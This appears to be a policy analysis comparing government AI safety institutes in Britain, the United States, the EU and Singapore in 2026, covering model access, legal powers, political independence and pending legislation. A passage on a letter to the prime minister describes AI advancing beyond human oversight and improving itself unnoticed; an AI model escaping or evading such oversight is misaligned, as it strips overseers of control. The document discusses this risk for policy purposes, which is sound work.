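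The argument for voluntary access is that a developer who wants to help will share far more than one who is only obeying the law. A useful test may need a special version of the model, an engineer who can explain its odd behaviour, and early notice of new models. A law could require all of these, but a reluctant company could still wait until the deadline, send only the version its lawyers had approved, and provide more documentation than testers could easily use. Companies would also have less reason to look for problems themselves if a regulator might see everything they wrote down. The American centre's experience gives this argument some support, because developers often give it models with weakened safeguards though no law requires them to.

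This argument describes day-to-day testing correctly, but it doesn't show that a government is better off without legal powers. Tax inspectors and bank supervisors get most of what they need by asking, partly because people know refusing has consequences. An institute could likewise have a right of access that it rarely used. But companies might then start treating its staff as inspectors, which is presumably why the Commons committee wants to give such powers to a separate regulator. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

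### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Union relies on legal powers instead. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce, through its AI Office, the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

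A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the British institute nor the American centre can impose a comparable penalty.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model only when the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, so the law leaves plenty of room for the cooperative approach. An Article 92 evaluation is closer to an investigation than to the routine testing that the British institute does before a launch.

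The act also applies only to models that a company puts on the EU market, which makes it a poor tool for seeing models early. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it would have a good argument that it had not put the model on the EU market and that the AI Office had no claim to it. If that argument succeeded, the office would have had no access to the model, like the British institute, despite having a better law.

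A direct conflict with Washington would be harder still. If the Commission demanded a model and the US government forbade the company to export it, the company would have to break one law or the other. The Commission could fine the company or keep its product out of Europe, but it couldn't compel access to the model. Europe faced a similar problem in June, before its powers took effect. When the export controls cut off foreign users, the Commission could only protest that security was a common problem and that the measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Minval.

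Legal powers help against a developer that prefers not to be examined, but much less when the developer's own government is the obstacle. They also don't supply people who can build a 32-step simulation. The AI Office has run cyber tests for the international network, so it has some technical staff, but Article 92 will be of little use if the Office's evaluators can only repeat tests the developer has already done.

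### Separating form from jurisdiction

The events of 2026 only partly show how an institute's form affects its access. In September the British institute's access shrank and then returned while its form stayed the same, so American policy can override any advantage the form gives. Being in a ministry isn't sufficient either, since Anthropic passed over the Canadian and Australian institutes, though they are also younger and smaller, and either difference could explain that decision. These events don't show whether a British institute with the same staff in a university would have received Mythos Preview in April.

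Developers could provide better evidence by publishing, for each major model, which government bodies received it, on what day, with which safeguards and for how long. If ministry institutes in several countries regularly got models before university centres of similar size and skill, institutional form would be a likely reason. If every institute outside the United States got them on the same day, or none got them, jurisdiction would be the better explanation. Developers could publish the list six months after a model's launch, since they might worry that earlier publication would reveal too much about their plans.

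The EU AI Office is a useful comparison with Britain's institute. Both are inside a government's executive and depend mainly on American companies for the most advanced models, but only the AI Office has legal powers over those companies. If it starts to receive models with reduced safeguards that Britain has to request as a favour, or keeps its access the next time the US government objects, that would be good evidence that legal powers improve access. Mistral, a French developer, would help to show whether location also matters, if France's INESIA sees its new models before the British and American institutes do.

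Testers' skill should be measured separately from their access, because a talented team with poor access and a weak team with good access can produce equally thin reports. An outside team could hide a set of weaknesses in an open-weight model, which would not require a developer's permission. Each member of the international network could then examine the model for the same number of days and with the same computing budget. The number of weaknesses each institute found would show how good its testers were. To measure the value of secret information, Britain and the United States could have two teams write tests for the same weapons risk, one with an intelligence briefing and one without, and let a cleared specialist judge which tests came closer to the real threat.

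## Independence from ministers and influence over decisions

People who follow AI safety institutes disagree about how close the testers should be to whoever has the authority to act on their results. Some want distance from political leaders, because a minister who controls the testers' jobs, money and publications can soften or bury a finding. Others want closeness, because leaders in a hurry listen to people they already know. In 2026 the White House removed the American centre's director and halted its reports on models, which supports the case for distance. But the president's advisers also made the year's biggest decisions about AI models with little help from the centre, which is evidence for the other side.

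### Four formal protections

By setting out an institute's existence and duties in statute, a government can protect its testers without moving them out of government. A minister who wants to close the institute or change its duties then has to win a vote in the legislature. This also makes the institute harder to improve, since new duties may need a vote.

A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can dismiss only for stated reasons such as misconduct, can bring them bad news without risking the job. Ministers still choose the director, and a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please them, which a single long term would remove.

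A separate budget is money that the legislature allocates to the institute by name. Without one, a department that dislikes a report can move the institute's money elsewhere and may never have to explain why.

A right to publish lets an institute release findings without a minister's permission. For AI testing, the right would need exceptions, because some results would help attackers and others contain developers' secrets. One workable rule would let security officials remove passages on a short list of grounds, as long as the published report marked each removal.

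| Protection | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No, the institute has no legal existence of its own | No, though a bill is before Congress | No, the designation brought no new law |
| Fixed-term director | None announced | No | Not public |
| Separate budget | Partly, a sum within a department's research budget | Largely, Congress appropriates up to $10 million a year for the centre | Partly, a grant that also pays for other work |
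| Right to publish | None in law, though the institute publishes often | None | None documented beyond academic custom |

The American centre has the best-protected funding of the three. It received $10 million in each of the three financial years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its funding survived a change of president and a new mandate. But stable funding did not protect its directors or its reports. The British institute has hardly any formal protection and publishes far more, so formal rules don't explain the difference in output. They matter mainly when a government becomes hostile to its own institute. The British government hasn't clearly done so, although some critics interpret the institute's 2025 renaming that way.

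### The American centre from April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out four days later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

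Appointing a director who used to work for a company he will have to test raises a reasonable concern, which a government can address by keeping him out of decisions about that company's models. Paul Christiano had led work on model alignment at OpenAI before becoming the centre's head of AI safety, and Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety in July. The White House therefore seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular, rather than to people from AI companies in general.

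Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had held senior posts in naval research. At around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only on 12 October, when CNA carried an account from The Information that dated it to six months earlier.

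In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with developers, which explains why the web page disappeared. In June, Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on AI security. Both details come from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order asked a new group to do what the centre already did. A national security memo the White House published at about the same time mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre.

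The halt was narrower than some later reports suggest. The centre and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July, and in November the centre released its draft guidance on measuring uplift. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* also lists assessments of two other Chinese models. The centre can evidently still publish methods and some findings about Chinese systems. Its assessments of American models seem to be missing, and those are the ones an administration close to American developers might prefer to keep quiet.

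A short pause was defensible because agencies were designing secret tests to decide which models the new framework would cover, and a public assessment might have revealed what they were looking for. But the pause continued after the White House called the framework final on 3 August, and members of Congress began asking about it that month.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official indicated that everyone had understood his appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This may be true, but the department had announced him in April as the scientific leader America needed, and never said why he left. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head while he looked for a successor. The department expected to name one within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

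The CNA report in October was mainly about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials, about a tenth of its roughly 30 staff, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described informal reporting to a White House office. This may be the same change. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

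### Interference or coordination

Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objected that the government wasn't explaining decisions of great public importance.

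The administration responds that the old arrangement didn't work. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. In June a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, had similarly described Trump's AI policy as the work of the whole government. Anyone who wants test results to influence decisions has to take this argument seriously, because the centre spent most of the year at a distance from the decision-makers. Being closer to the White House could also bring the centre more money. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, and he would be well placed to argue for them.

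But the argument explains only the movement of staff. The White House could have brought the testers into its meetings and left them free to publish, as Britain largely does. Better coordination did not require removing Burns either. Staff who report to Cairncross would also find it hard to publish a result he wanted to keep secret. He helped to stop the centre's publications, and his office was behind the September request to keep new models from British testers.

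A safety institute can be part of a government department and still publish its test results. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. That agency is part of the Department of Transportation and answers to a member of the cabinet. Car buyers expect to see crash-test results, so people would notice if the results for a popular car never appeared. Nobody outside the US government has a full list of the AI models the centre has tested, so its missing reports are much harder to spot.

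### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

When the administration first responded to Mythos, seven officials took part in the discussions, according to a Politico report that Transformer summarises. They included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, but nobody from the centre. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

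Transformer concludes that the centre was only peripherally involved. That seems right for the decision to block the models but may be too strong for the decision to restore them. The Financial Express cites a Politico report that Fall was behind the discussions with senior Anthropic executives on how to restore access. If those talks settled which safeguards Anthropic had to add, the centre influenced the terms, though it had no say over whether to impose the controls. The public can't check this, because neither the centre nor Anthropic has published a record of the talks.

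The evidence on GPT-5.6 is thinner, but Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to both the delay in the model's release and its later approval. Companies seem to have valued the centre more than the White House did. In June, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the sophistication of its testing. OpenAI had its own reasons for this support, since it was probably less worried by a tester it already knew than by a new process run by security agencies. But it also had a great deal to lose from a bad test, and so little reason to praise an incompetent tester.

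Other agencies have since taken on more of the work. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The White House named Commerce and Homeland Security as participants but did not name the centre, according to NDTV. The executive order had already let the NSA choose which models to cover.

In October, Trump put the Super Intelligence Force above all these agencies to coordinate them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton can get secret information about threats more easily than anyone at Commerce, and other agencies should cooperate when he asks them to. No public document requires him to ask for the centre's assessment before each major decision, but if he did, the centre would have more influence than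 it ever had under Lutnick.

Toh sees the choice of leaders as a sign that the administration wants to treat model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This is a real risk with an intelligence chief in charge, though the force also includes the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. A more practical problem is that the president now has too many sources of advice. He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers and asked companies to police themselves. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies also set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders. The administration hasn't given a clear answer.

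### The letter to Andy Burnham

Britain's institute reached its head of government much more easily. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their four-page letter of 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

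They were concerned mainly because developers now use AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell thought this could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine. They cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake in that checking could carry over into the next model. Signs that AI was improving itself without people might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

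De Zoete and Burnikell also said this might not happen soon, because shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress and AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from developers' internal estimates. The institute therefore depends on developers for some of the figures in its advice to the prime minister, as well as for models to test.

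Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day and quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other committees of the House of Commons. He also sent the committee his own letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). On the same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees settle questions between departments, so a warning from the institute could now reach, in one meeting, all the ministers who would have to act on it. But 10 Downing Street tasked the Cabinet committee with unlocking AI's opportunities as well as managing it safely, and didn't say whether anyone from the institute would attend.

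This is strong evidence of access, but weaker evidence that the letter changed a decision. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and he suspected that the attackers had used AI. The letter probably gave him expert support for something he was already planning to do.

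It is even harder to tell whether the letter shows independence. De Zoete and Burnikell were frank about the limits of current safety methods, which must have displeased some of the companies the government wants to attract. But Burnham chose to publish the letter, and a grave warning from his own experts helps him by making the Manchester Compact he wants from the G20 look more urgent. The institute also planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, an approach that fits existing government policy. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the technology company Datactic, went further in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, saying that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

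This letter doesn't show whether the institute is independent, because an obedient one could also have written it. An obedient institute would behave differently only if the prime minister didn't want to hear a finding. De Zoete's September letter to the chair of the Commons business committee is slightly better evidence of independence, because it discussed Mythos 5.1 openly when ministers were avoiding the subject. But the press had already reported the loss of access by then.

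### Bills in Congress

The simplest American reform would establish the centre in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In Transformer's view, the legal basis would give the centre some protection from political pressure and might help it attract staff.

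The case against the bill is that it would make a weak institution permanent. Obernolte himself said the money was too little for the centre's duties, and he offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. More importantly, a name, a legal basis and a larger budget wouldn't have saved Burns or the June publications. The law would also need to protect the director and give the centre a right to publish.

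Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill hadn't reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but considers the timing uncertain because Trump will still be president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A bill with unanimous committee support has a better chance than most, and a Democratic majority may be keener to limit the White House's control of the centre.

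The draft Great American AI Act was more ambitious. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. It would increase the centre's budget and move the centre out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also license and oversee independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

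Opponents object most to a different part of the draft, a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that it would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The licensing role could also make developers more reluctant to show the centre their unreleased models.

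Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft among several committees rather than introducing it as a single bill. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. In September that bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

A rival bill would give the main role to the NSA. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to submit certain models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline. Two House committees now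 have the bill.

This proposal would give test results more influence than any other, because a company could no longer ignore them. But a secretive intelligence agency would do the testing, and the public might learn even less than it does now. The centre could lose its best reason for seeing unreleased models, unless the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, gave it part of the work.

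### Moving the American centre

The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, to another Commerce office or a separate agency within the department. Some members of the science committee have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer. They argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about an American product. The Energy Department also has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

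Moving the centre out of NIST would have drawbacks. NIST's reputation for careful measurement gives people a reason to trust the centre's assessments. The War Department buys and uses AI, so it would have its own conflicts of interest, and any security department would probably publish less. Moving the centre also wouldn't stop a president from choosing its director. In 2026 most of the pressure came from the White House, which could apply it just as easily at the Energy Department. Transformer doesn't expect the centre to leave NIST soon.

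### A statute for the British institute

A British law could give testers powers over developers, such as a right to see models, or it could protect testers from ministers. People often treat these two reforms as one. The Commons business committee has mostly asked for powers over developers. Even if the institute gained a right of access, ministers could still move its director and delay its reports.

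The government hadn't committed to either reform by the end of November. In his announcement on the 30th, Burnham promised to pass a bill on cyber security but didn't mention a law for the institute. He didn't need a law to set up the Cabinet committee, and a later prime minister could abolish it just as quickly.

The strongest reason to keep the present arrangement is that it works. A full statutory body would need its own board, accounts and lawyers, and the institute changed departments only in July. Parliament might also give it duties that suit the AI of 2026 but not that of 2029. Distance from the prime minister could also weaken the institute's role abroad. That role matters because, as Taylor writes, the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China while they develop more powerful agents.

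A short law could avoid most of these problems. It could leave the institute in the Cabinet Office, give the director a single term of five or six years, and require the institute to publish its main findings, apart from listed exceptions. The prime minister would still get the first briefing, but the law's purpose would be to stop ministers from secretly withholding embarrassing reports. It would be easier to pass now, while the government and the institute are on good terms, than after a dispute.

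### Does a university protect Singapore's testers?

The Singapore institute's researchers are more independent of ministers than their British or American counterparts in two respects. A university employs them, so a minister can't dismiss one by instructing a department. They also build their careers on published papers, which gives them a personal reason to resist suppression of their findings.

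The state still provides the institute's funding and mandate. A government that disliked the institute's work could let the grant end or give the role to another university, without censoring any papers. Much of the institute's influence also comes from its direct reporting of results to IMDA, the agency that makes AI policy. If the researchers fell out with IMDA, they could probably still publish in journals, but they would lose their easiest way of affecting policy.

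Much of the evidence about the institute's independence isn't public, including whether the grant lets IMDA review papers before publication, who can remove the centre's director, and whether officials have ever asked for changes. The two models in the institute's joint test of agents for the international network were unnamed, so the poor scores embarrassed no particular company. Leaving them unnamed was a shared decision and may have been a condition of the test. But it means one of the institute's most critical findings is weak evidence of its independence from a government that is also courting AI companies.

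### An unwelcome finding, published and acted on

The best evidence of an institute's independence and influence would be a finding that political leaders didn't want, which the institute published anyway and which then changed a decision. A useful record would show when the testers reached their conclusion, when they told ministers, when they published it and what anyone did next. Without those dates, an institute can look influential when it only advised leaders to do what they had already decided.

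In Britain, ministers might struggle most to accept a finding that voluntary testing had failed, because it would contradict their own policy. Burnham has asked for a review of every department's cyber defences after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If the institute found that an AI system the government had bought was part of the problem, it would have to criticise ministers rather than companies. In Singapore, a critical report on a named model from Anthropic or OpenAI would be a good test of independence, since the government now has close ties to both companies.

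In the United States, some of the evidence may already exist. The centre has continued testing since June, so it presumably has unpublished assessments of American models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the incoming Democratic majorities have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. If they obtain the centre's reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, they can compare what the testers wrote with what the president's advisers decided, and see whether anyone changed the findings in between.
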